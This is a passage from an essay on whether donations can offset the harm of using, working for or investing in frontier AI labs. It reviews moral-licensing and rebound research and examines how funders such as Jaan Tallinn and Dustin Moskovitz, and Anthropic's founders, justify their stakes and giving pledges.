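A rebound is different because it doesn't depend on having done anything good. People who buy a more efficient car may drive further because each kilometre costs them less in fuel. Similarly, an offset can reduce the guilt an activity causes. *Does Absolution Promote Sin?* (Harding and Rapson, 2018) models this for household electricity. Someone who worries about emissions uses electricity until the benefit of one more unit equals its price, *p*, plus the guilt it causes, *γ*. If she buys offsets, the guilt disappears but she pays the price of the offset, *π*, so she uses electricity until the benefit equals *p* + *π*. She therefore uses more whenever *π* < *γ*.

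Suppose each extra dollar of chatbot use causes the subscriber 30 cents' worth of guilt. At Dickens's median price of 6 cents, offsetting lowers the full cost, including guilt, from $1.30 to $1.06, so we should expect her to use the chatbot more. If she instead donates a dollar for every dollar she spends, the cost rises to $2 and we should expect her to use it less. She would then need a reason to donate other than guilt, since the donation costs more than the 30 cents' worth of guilt it removes. Harding and Rapson's model also predicts that use increases most among people who felt guiltiest, because they were holding back the most. For AI, those would be the people who fear it most.

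A rebound does no harm if the offset really covers the extra use. Licensing is harder to contain because it can affect unrelated behaviour. An engineer who gives to AI safety might feel free to skip a tedious safety check, and an offset for his coding wouldn't cover that.

### What laboratory studies found

In classic experiments published in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave people a chance to show that they weren't prejudiced, then asked them about a hiring decision. People who had already shown this were more willing to favour a white man or say that a job suited men better.

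Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong's 2010 experiments are closer to offsetting. University of Toronto students shopped in an online store that sold either green or conventional products. The green shoppers shared less money with another person afterwards, and in a second experiment they lied and cheated more. Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh (2010) point out in *The Behavioral Response to Voluntary Provision of an Environmental Public Good* that the students didn't choose their store. People who choose to buy an offset may react differently. The result is also doubtful, because Jan Urban and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2019 with larger samples.

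*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average difference between groups of 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). This means that about 62% of people in the control group behave better than the average person who has just done something good. A study with two equal groups needs about 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, but the average study had 81. Small studies often miss a real effect, and those that detect one tend to overestimate it.

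Researchers are also more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Kuper and Bott corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, using two statistical methods. One reduced the estimated effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other to 0.18. They suspect that the true effect lies between the two. Blanken's team had itself failed to reproduce two well-known licensing experiments in 2014, although its samples gave it a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones.

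*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, offers an explanation for the mixed results. It sorts the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants chose.

| Who could see the choices? | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Others were present but not watching | 0.27 | −0.01 |
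| Somebody was watching or would see the answers | 0.65 | 0.51 |

These results suggest that people relax once they have shown others that they are good, because keeping a reputation takes less effort than earning one. If good deeds gave people license mainly in their own eyes, an audience shouldn't matter. The results could also explain why so many replications failed, since researchers had moved their experiments online, where nobody watches the participants. However, the corrected figure of 0.51 comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.79.

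Rotella and colleagues also tested whether licensing is stronger when the later act is morally ambiguous, as the credentials explanation predicts, and found no difference. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers, not the participants, judged how ambiguous each act was.

A subscriber who sets up a monthly donation and tells nobody should therefore expect little licensing, while an engineer whose colleagues all know about his pledge has more reason to worry about it. Ladish valued offsets partly as public commitments, but the publicity may make it easier for donors to relax their standards.

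Some of the experiments only asked people what good deeds they intended to do, and Rotella and colleagues found no clear difference between the results of these and of experiments with real deeds. If intending to give is enough, an investor who promises to donate once he sells his shares could feel freer to do harm for years before a charity receives anything.

### Electricity bills and hot showers

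Laboratory experiments usually measure what people do a few minutes after a good deed. Utilities' billing records cover years and track an activity that people were trying to offset.

Jacobsen and colleagues studied a programme in Memphis, Tennessee, that let households pay for green electricity in blocks of 150 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, roughly an eighth of an average household's use, at $4 per block. They compared the bills of 910 households that joined with those of about 30,000 that didn't, before and after enrolment. They also compared households that joined at different times, in case those that joined differed from those that didn't.

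Participants as a whole didn't change their electricity use significantly. Nearly half bought the minimum of one block, and they increased their use by 2.5%, or about 30 kWh a month. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a "buy-in" mentality, in which people feel they have done their part once they have paid the entry price. The increase cancelled a fifth of the block's 150 kWh benefit, leaving 120 kWh.

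Harding and Rapson studied a closer match to an offset. From 2007, the Californian utility PG&E let customers offset all the emissions from their electricity for about a quarter of a cent per kWh. The average participant in the study paid $1.35 a month. They compared 748 households that joined with 13,449 that didn't, and found that participants used 1% to 3% more electricity after joining. The increase was 1.8% in the first month, but it faded, and there was no economically significant overall effect in the long run. Low-income households had a lasting increase of 11.6%, but this is one of many subgroup results and could be due to chance.

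Neither study assigned households to a programme at random. Harding and Rapson acknowledge that some people may have joined because they already expected to use more electricity. A family about to install air conditioning might feel guilty in advance and buy offsets, and the offsets would seem to have caused an increase that would have happened anyway.

*The behavioral response to a corporate carbon offset program* (Günther, Staake and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in a German youth hostel. Over eight weeks and 9,999 showers, guests who learned of the hostel's carbon offset programme used 5.4% to 15.5% more than the control group. When guests also saw their consumption as they showered, the increase disappeared.

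The hostel paid for the offsets, so its guests hadn't done anything good themselves. They had earned no moral credit and had no new proof of their good character, so a rebound explains their behaviour better than licensing does. They also didn't pay for each extra minute of hot water. Chatbot subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee are in a similar position. They may use the chatbot more freely if the lab advertises its own spending on safety, even if they donate nothing themselves.

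An employer's good works can also lead its staff to behave worse. According to Chicago Booth, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. When the employer introduced a programme of good works, 20% more workers shirked their main task. The published version, from 2021, covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a 24% increase. List and Momeni attribute the increase to licensing.

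The workers harmed their employer, whereas an offsetter worries about harming the public. At a frontier lab, the effect of shirking would depend on which duties staff neglected. Neglecting work that makes models more capable would slow AI development, while neglecting safety checks would add to the danger.

### How large a rebound undoes an offset?

Suppose an activity does one unit of harm, and a donation cancels a share *s* of whatever harm the activity does. If donating leads the person to increase the activity by a fraction *g*, the remaining harm is

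(1 + *g*)(1 − *s*).

This is more than the original unit when

*g* > *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

The formula applies only if the donation grows with the activity, as PG&E's charge did. If the donation stays the same, as in Memphis, the remaining harm is 1 + *g* − *s*, and total harm rises if *g* > *s*.

| Share of the original harm cancelled | Break-even growth if the donation grows too | Break-even growth if the donation is fixed |
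|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 17.5% | 21% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 900% | 90% |
| 100% | No growth is enough | 100% |

In the previous section's example, the subscriber could count on 17.5% of her gift. Even at that share, she would have to increase her use of AI by about a fifth before the donation did more harm than good.

The rebounds in the electricity studies are much smaller than that. An increase of 3% would undo the benefit of PG&E's programme only if its offsets cancelled less than 3% of the harm they were supposed to cancel. The highest estimate from the hostel, 15.5%, is more worrying. Even with that rebound, the hostel's programme would have reduced emissions if its payments grew with consumption and its offsets cancelled more than about 13% of the emissions they were supposed to cancel. Carbon credits of the average quality that Probst and colleagues found, with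 about one in six real, would be just good enough. Credits from the Chinese wind farms had no significant effect, so they wouldn't make up for any rebound.

People may rely on a weak offset as much as on a strong one. In a field experiment with 255,000 customers of an online supermarket, Rodemeier (2024) found that demand for carbon offsets depended on their price but, at first, not on how much carbon they removed. Customers became slightly more sensitive to the amount removed after repeatedly seeing different amounts. If a nearly useless offset relieves as much guilt as a good one, *g* stays the same while *s* falls towards zero. A contributor who gives to a safety charity without checking what it does runs this risk.

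AI spending also tends to change in jumps, because the subscriber can't buy 2% more of a monthly plan the way households can use 2% more electricity. An average increase of 2% could mean that one subscriber in 450 moved from a $20 plan to a $200 one while the rest kept their $20 plans. Her spending grows by 900%, so her donation has to grow with it and cancel at least 90% of the harm. Similarly, if giving to AI safety makes the engineer comfortable enough to stay for a fifth year when he would have left after four, his contribution grows by 25%, and his donations have to cancel at least 20% of the harm over all five years.

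The formula doesn't apply to someone who would never have started without the offset. Suppose a woman has avoided chatbots because she fears AI, then reads about donation offsets and subscribes. Without the offset, she would have done no harm, so offering it made the world worse unless her donation cancels all the harm from her subscription. The electricity studies couldn't detect this effect because every household already had electricity. Many people worried about AI are still deciding whether to subscribe or apply for a job at an AI company, so this effect may matter more for AI than any change in how much current subscribers and employees contribute.

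### When giving strengthens commitment

Good deeds can also lead to more good deeds, which psychologists call moral consistency. After correcting for publication bias, Rotella and colleagues estimated an overall effect of −0.08 across all the experiments, which is weak evidence that people who had done something good behaved slightly better afterwards than people who hadn't.

Researchers have studied when a good deed leads people to behave worse afterwards (licensing) and when it leads them to keep behaving well (consistency). Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), finds that people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how a deed relates to their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024) reports that good deeds that require no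 sacrifice lead to licensing, while those that require one encourage consistency. It also reports more licensing after recent deeds than distant ones, and among people who feel they have made progress towards a moral goal than among those who feel committed to it. Donnelly adds that the question is still not well understood.

If these findings hold up, cheap offsets risk leading people to do more harm. Dickens's median of $1.20 a month costs the subscriber almost nothing, and she may take the word "offset" to mean that she owed a specific sum and has now paid it. A donation of a tenth of the engineer's $400,000 salary is harder to forget. In Memphis, only the households that paid the minimum used more electricity afterwards, which fits this pattern. But households chose how much to pay, so the bigger donors may have cared more to begin with.

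Ladish expected offsets to work in this direction, by training people to notice the harms they contribute to. A subscriber who donates every month might start reading the charity's reports, take the danger more seriously and eventually cancel her subscription. But the effect depends on which value donors think they are being consistent with. An engineer who sees his gifts as opposition to a dangerous race may become more willing to leave his lab. If he sees them as support for careful labs, consistency could tie him more closely to his employer, as his salary may already do.

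Contributors can also copy the arrangements that prevented a rebound. The subscriber could set a limit on her AI spending before she begins donating and keep a running total, as the hostel's guests watched their water use. She could also make her donations rise with her spending. Jacobsen and colleagues describe another green-electricity programme in which participants paid extra for every unit they used, and their consumption fell by about as much as would be expected from the higher price.

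### Testing contributors to AI

None of these studies tested people who work for frontier labs, use their products or invest in them. The LessWrong user who proposed an offset pledge for lab staff named moral licensing as something to avoid, but didn't say how large the effect might be.

A good test would take chatbot users who have already agreed to donate and randomly assign half to start at once and half to start six months later. Because the groups would be similar, researchers wouldn't mistake donors' existing plans for an effect of donating. They would compare each group's spending on all AI services, including upgrades and cancellations. People who are waiting might already feel entitled to spend more on AI because they intend to give, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers could detect this if, before inviting anyone to donate, they randomly set aside a third group from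 the same pool and never invited it.

Two additions would help identify the mechanism. Researchers could donate on behalf of some users without asking them to pay, as the hostel did for its guests. If those users increased their spending as much as the donors did, a rebound would be a likelier explanation than licensing. Researchers could also publish the names of some donors, chosen at random from those who consent, to test whether an audience makes licensing worse.

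The study would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% increase in spending, if the standard deviation of spending between users is about equal to the average. Adjusting for each person's past spending could reduce this to about 7,500 if past spending predicts later spending very well (a correlation of 0.9). A test of whether offsets attract *new* subscribers would need a separate sample of people who don't yet pay for a chatbot, and would offer the donation to half of them.

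Frontier labs employ too few engineers for a study to detect a 2% change in how hard they work, but a study could detect a large change in how many stay. If a donation scheme raised the share who stay another year from 80% to 90%, a study with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Researchers should also record whether donors become less willing to report dangerous practices, since data on spending and length of service wouldn't show that harm.

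## How have safety funders who invested in AI labs defended doing both?

Some of the richest AI safety funders have publicly explained why they also own part of a frontier lab. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is the closest real example of an investor who bought shares in a small lab and donates part of the gain.

### Displacing careless money

Tallinn was sceptical about the danger from AI until 2009, when he talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI for four hours at an airport restaurant. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he then became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí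 lidstvo* repeats a more modest reason he gave an Estonian newspaper: he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people.

When Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, a $124 million Series A in 2021. The round valued Anthropic at $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Tallinn was glad to see a lab focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI whom he trusted to represent his worries, rather than taking one himself. He invested again in 2022, and CzechCrunch, citing Forbes, puts his total investment at about $60 million.

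In April 2023, Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded hadn't signed it. Anthropic said it doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn complained that people at the labs worried in private but avoided acting on it publicly. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that labs may use to train new models.

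Tallinn's Plan A was to influence the labs, not to offset his investments in them. If his money had made the labs safer than they would otherwise have been, his investments would have needed no offset. After he lost faith in that plan, his defence depended more on what he could do with the returns.

### Investing in AI and spending the proceeds

Tallinn later answered his critics on LessWrong. He summarised his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said he was open to improving it, but that any better policy had to take account of three facts as he saw them:

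- **The labs would get the money anyway.** Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and in most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capitalists pay for Anthropic from the start.
- **His giving grows with his wealth.**
- **Safety work needs his money more if AI moves fast.**

The claim about funding is an argument from replaceability, and Tallinn's account of the founders complicates it. He thinks they turned to investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, his money wasn't interchangeable with a venture capitalist's, though it may also have made Anthropic more careful, which would count in his favour. He also admitted that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

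Tallinn's giving has grown. Another participant noted that grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's list. But he said the amount he could give depended on cryptocurrency prices and on how much of his wealth he could sell. Little of this money can have come from his Anthropic shares, which he described as hard to turn into cash. Most of those grants therefore can't count as benefits of the investment in the package argument.

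### Mission hedging

The claim that safety work needs more money when AI moves fast is an argument for mission hedging, which means investing in what one fears to have more money to oppose it if it grows. A climate charity that buys oil shares is the standard example. If the world keeps burning oil, the shares gain value, and the charity has more to spend when its work matters most.

Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest for AI safety and thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. The units of danger in this example are made up.

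| | AI moves fast | AI moves slowly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI shares | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Value of a broad fund | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Danger that $1 million of safety work removes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Danger removed after buying AI shares | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| Danger removed after buying the broad fund | 600 | 200 | 400 |

Both investments earn the same on average, but the AI shares pay for a quarter more protection. If *W* is the donor's wealth and *v* is the danger that each dollar removes, the expected benefit is

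E[*W* × *v*] = E[*W*] × E[*v*] + Cov(*W*, *v*).

The covariance measures how much wealth and the value of safety work rise and fall together. In the table it is 100 units, which is the whole advantage of the AI shares, so the hedge is worth making only if the investment itself adds less than 100 units of danger.

A donor can keep that added danger very low by buying shares from other investors. In 2021, for example, Tallinn could have bought stock in Google, which already owned DeepMind. Google's stock has since grown far less than Anthropic's, but nobody knew in 2021 that it would. Mission hedging is a reason for a safety funder to own AI shares, but a much weaker reason to give a new lab its first capital, which adds more danger than almost any other way of investing in AI.

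### Shares that nobody can sell in time

A hedge also has to pay out before the danger arrives. When a participant asked Tallinn whether he expected to get any profits from Anthropic before a catastrophe, he agreed that illiquidity was a big constraint and that his policy doesn't work well if dangerous AI comes very soon. This weakness is serious because the hedge is meant for very fast progress. If AI moves fast and the donor in the table can't sell their AI shares in time, the donor removes no danger in that case, and their average falls from 500 units to 50.

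Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 has partly solved the problem. CzechCrunch estimates that Tallinn's stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he had invested. His exact holding isn't public, and Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of it differ by billions of euros. He can't sell yet. Most earlier shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027, which is in the middle of the period when Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

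Gains from AI shares may also never reach a safety charity. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded work on the danger from AI, and FTX put $500 million into Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the stake sold for $884 million, and Fortune (2025) reports that the proceeds went to customers who had lost money, who had the first claim to them. Anyone who had counted on that stake to fund safety work would have received nothing from it to offset the capital Anthropic had already spent.

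### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money and decision theory, also had the chance to invest in Anthropic but declined. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or safety views, or to take part personally in something he thought raised the risk of extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

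Somebody later asked him whether he regretted missing a 350-fold return, which could have paid for a lot of good work. He said he didn't, partly because he struggles to find people he can trust not to do more harm than good. He gave MIRI as an example. When it was trying to build a safe AI itself, he thought it should campaign for a pause. Now that it does, he worries that it focuses too much on misalignment and is too sure of its case, which could cause a backlash if alignment turns out to be fairly easy and other dangers remain. He had often regretted trying to direct resources to other people. Investing in a lab to fund donations would make sense to him only if the donations were clearly beneficial.

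If Dai is right about charities, the hedge is worthless, since extra wealth does no good when *v* is zero or negative. When a critic asked Tallinn whether the safety work he had funded made up for the competition he had encouraged, he agreed that this was an open question. He said that uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm often comes up in debates over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The fund tries to limit this uncertainty by combining several evaluators' estimates of what more money would achieve at each charity. This protects Tallinn against one person's bad judgement, but not against a mistake that all the evaluators share.

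Tallinn also took the worry about signalling seriously. It made him hesitate in 2021, and he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader of MIRI. But a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't seem obviously better to him. As a compromise, the critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a startup before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for. Tallinn replied that he could hardly remember having such concerns about any company outside AI. That is a good reason to think he would rarely need to publish warnings, but they would still be useful for the AI companies he invests in.

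A conflict of interest is harder to assess. Someone with $15.6 billion in a company has a strong motive to think well of it. Yet Tallinn doesn't seem to have kept quiet because of his shares. While he held them, he backed a pause and a cap on computing power, either of which could have cost him a fortune. People who hope for his grants might still avoid criticising the company he part-owns, and nobody would notice that they had held back.

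### If every safety funder did the same

Tallinn conceded that his critics have a fair point if one thinks about policies instead of single acts, citing functional decision theory, under which you choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the way you do. One investor who stays out of a funding round changes very little, but if everyone who shared his outlook had stayed out, Anthropic might have lost other support as well as money. The critic argued that the whole AI safety community could have refused to help start another lab, which would have deprived Anthropic of much of its early support, but admitted that the community would then have alienated the founders and given up its influence over them and its share of the gains. Tallinn was certain that the founders would have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms.

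Dai's refusal prompted Tallinn's concession, but Dai doesn't accept the argument. He thinks people differ so much in their values, tolerance for risk and views about AI that hardly anyone's decision is tied to anyone else's in the way the theory requires. His own reasons for refusing were closer to common sense morality.

The argument doesn't need an unusual decision theory, though. Only a few rich people were both worried about AI and willing to fund Anthropic in 2021, and they could have discussed what to do together. Each could truthfully say that his own money was replaceable. But each of Parfit's torturers could similarly say that his own action made no noticeable difference to any victim's pain, even though together they caused severe pain.

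Mission hedging also works less well as more people do it. The table assumed that a dollar of safety work is worth three times as much when AI moves fast. But if every safety funder owns AI shares, they all get rich in that case, and the best projects are easily funded. Suppose a million dollars then removes only one unit of danger, the same as when AI moves slowly. AI shares and the broad fund now each remove 200 units on average, so AI shares no longer have an advantage. If AI shares crash, the funders all become poorer at once, while the models that labs have already built remain as dangerous as before.

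Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the money that people with new AI fortunes will give away. The technology site TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier labs increasingly depends on what the labs are worth. A funder without AI shares would have less to give in a boom, but could keep funding that scrutiny after a crash.

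### Moskovitz gives up the gain

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, took part in the same $124 million round as Tallinn. His wife and partner in philanthropy, Cari Tuna, told Forbes India's *Change agents* that the investment came "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". Their foundation had also given OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was presenting itself as a project to make AI safe. Neither the couple nor the foundation owns any of OpenAI, so the grant earned them nothing to spend on safety later. It also shows that a donation meant to make AI safer can end up helping to build a frontier lab.

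In early 2025, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they did this so that any large return would go back into philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. If that estimate used Anthropic's $183 billion valuation from two months earlier, the stake was about 0.27% of the company. A share of that size would be worth roughly $4 billion at the flotation price, ignoring any dilution since. The couple haven't said which nonprofit holds the stake.

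The transfer affects Moskovitz, an investor, in the same way that Jay Bailey's pledge affects Bailey. Moskovitz can no longer get richer when Anthropic does, so he has less reason to excuse the company. His philanthropy can still get richer, however, and the people who run it may not want the shares to fall. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder that became Coefficient Giving, also has personal ties to Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and later took a job at the company.

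Giving the shares away also doesn't undo the investment. Anthropic spent the couple's money years ago, and whatever danger that money added is the same whoever owns the shares now. An offset that relies on the proceeds requires the gain to do some good, and the transfer makes that more likely. But the couple have given most to global health so far, and Tuna hasn't promised this gain to AI safety.

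### What Anthropic's founders promised

Anthropic's seven founders are in a different position, because they run the lab as well as owning part of it. Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out how much founders, staff and company have said they will give. Converted to the offer price, the sums are:

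| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | $70 billion | Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will pay anything out |
| Shares that employees have pledged | About $20 billion | Many employees have to wait until spring 2027 |
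| Anthropic's match for employees | About $46 billion | It depends on the employees' gifts |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing calls the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the filing doesn't set their timing, amounts or recipients.

Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. An engineer who qualifies for the higher rate can direct $40,000 to AI safety by donating $10,000 of stock. The engineer and the company can't both count the full $40,000 as an offset.

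Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a set level. But the fund is a company owned by Anthropic, so unlike a charitable foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, as The New Indian Express points out. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, so the fund can't pay for the kind of campaign that would help most if faster AI development is harmful.

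Giving shares away usually means giving up votes, too, but the founders have arranged to keep theirs. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that each founder keeps a say in how to use it while holding at least 2% of his or her original stake. A founder could therefore donate 98% of the shares and have as much influence over the lab's speed as before. (A separate trust can appoint most of the board.)

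The pledge also costs the founders less than its stated value because of how the United States taxes gifts of shares. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and never pay tax on the gain. Suppose a founder would owe 24% on the gain and pays 35% on other income. If he sold $100 of shares that cost him almost nothing, he would keep $76. If he donated them instead, he would save $35 in tax, provided he had enough other income to deduct the gift from, so the gift would cost him $41. The charity can still use the full $100 to reduce danger, but the government loses money that might also have done some good, and a full account of the gift would subtract that lost good.

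### Do they call it offsetting?

None of these people has described the gifts as a way to make up for speeding up AI. Amodei says he made the pledge because AI could concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society". The wish to give also predates the lab. KSL reports that Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls discussing with Amodei which causes could do the most good when they were both doctoral students. An Associated Press story on Boston 25 News does use the word "offset", but it refers to the fund making up for instability that AI may cause for workers.

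Whether the gifts are offsets depends on what the givers intend. If Amodei believes that Anthropic makes the world safer, he isn't trying to offset anything, and his pledge is an ordinary promise to give. Tallinn's giving is closer to an offset, because he admits that his investment may have done harm and ties his giving to it. But he doesn't claim that the giving excuses the investment, which he defends by arguing that it changed little and pays for safety work.

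Whether the founders' gifts would make up for any wrong they have done depends on where the money goes. Charities that work on global health and animal welfare are hoping for a share. Gifts to them would be off-target, like Hiroki's donation to UNICEF, but might still do an enormous amount of good. At the Malaria Consortium's rate of at least one life saved for every $6,000, $112 billion would save almost 19 million people. Raising the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by about a quarter of a percentage point would cause as many deaths, on average. The gifts would actually save far fewer people, because nobody could spend that much on malaria at that rate. The comparison also leaves out future generations.

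Even if the total benefit of global health donations matched the total harm, most of the people whom the founders may have endangered would not benefit. A child who would otherwise die of malaria gains far more from the donations than she loses from a small rise in the risk of an AI catastrophe, but a schoolteacher in Canada bears the added risk without benefiting. The *ex ante* defence therefore fails for global health donations, whereas a donation that lowered the risk of the catastrophe itself would protect both of them.

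Anthropic has suggested that the Public Benefit Fund could directly pay people who lose work because of AI. A payment to the translator who lost her living would be a compensatory offset. It would address a complaint that alignment research can't, though it wouldn't show that Anthropic was entitled to put her out of work. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, warns in The New Indian Express that it may be hard to tell who has been affected.

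### What they knew when they chose

Tallinn couldn't have known that Anthropic would grow 260-fold, so his decision shouldn't be judged by the $15.6 billion. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that he hadn't expected it to be profitable at all, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. If that is right, "invest and spend the proceeds" can't have been his main reason in 2021. Suppose he had given such a result a 1% chance and expected to get nothing back otherwise. The expected value of his $60 million investment would then have been $156 million, compared with $90 million in a broad fund that grew by half. Someone making the package argument could credit the investment with the $66 million difference, plus something for the hedge, since such a result was most likely if AI moved fast, but not with billions.

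By the same rule, some of the criticism of Tallinn is unfair. In 2021, nobody knew that a chatbot would set off a race, and it was reasonable to hope to influence a careful lab. But he knew that backing another lab might speed up AI development, because he had worried about proliferation himself. He had also watched Google buy DeepMind, which showed that an early investor's influence may not last. He knew more when he invested again in 2022, so that decision is harder to defend. Moskovitz's choice in 2021 was much like Tallinn's, and if Tuna is right that nobody could yet see a profit in it, the later gain can't justify it either.

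Tallinn has doubted since 2023 that anyone should build what Anthropic is building, but keeping stock he bought long ago gives the company no new money, and selling it wouldn't slow Anthropic down much. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* reports that he declined to comment on his stake before the flotation. Once the lockup ends, he will be able to use the shares to fund safety grants whenever he likes. If he keeps them as a hedge, he is betting that a dollar will do more for safety later than now, and that there will still be time to spend it.
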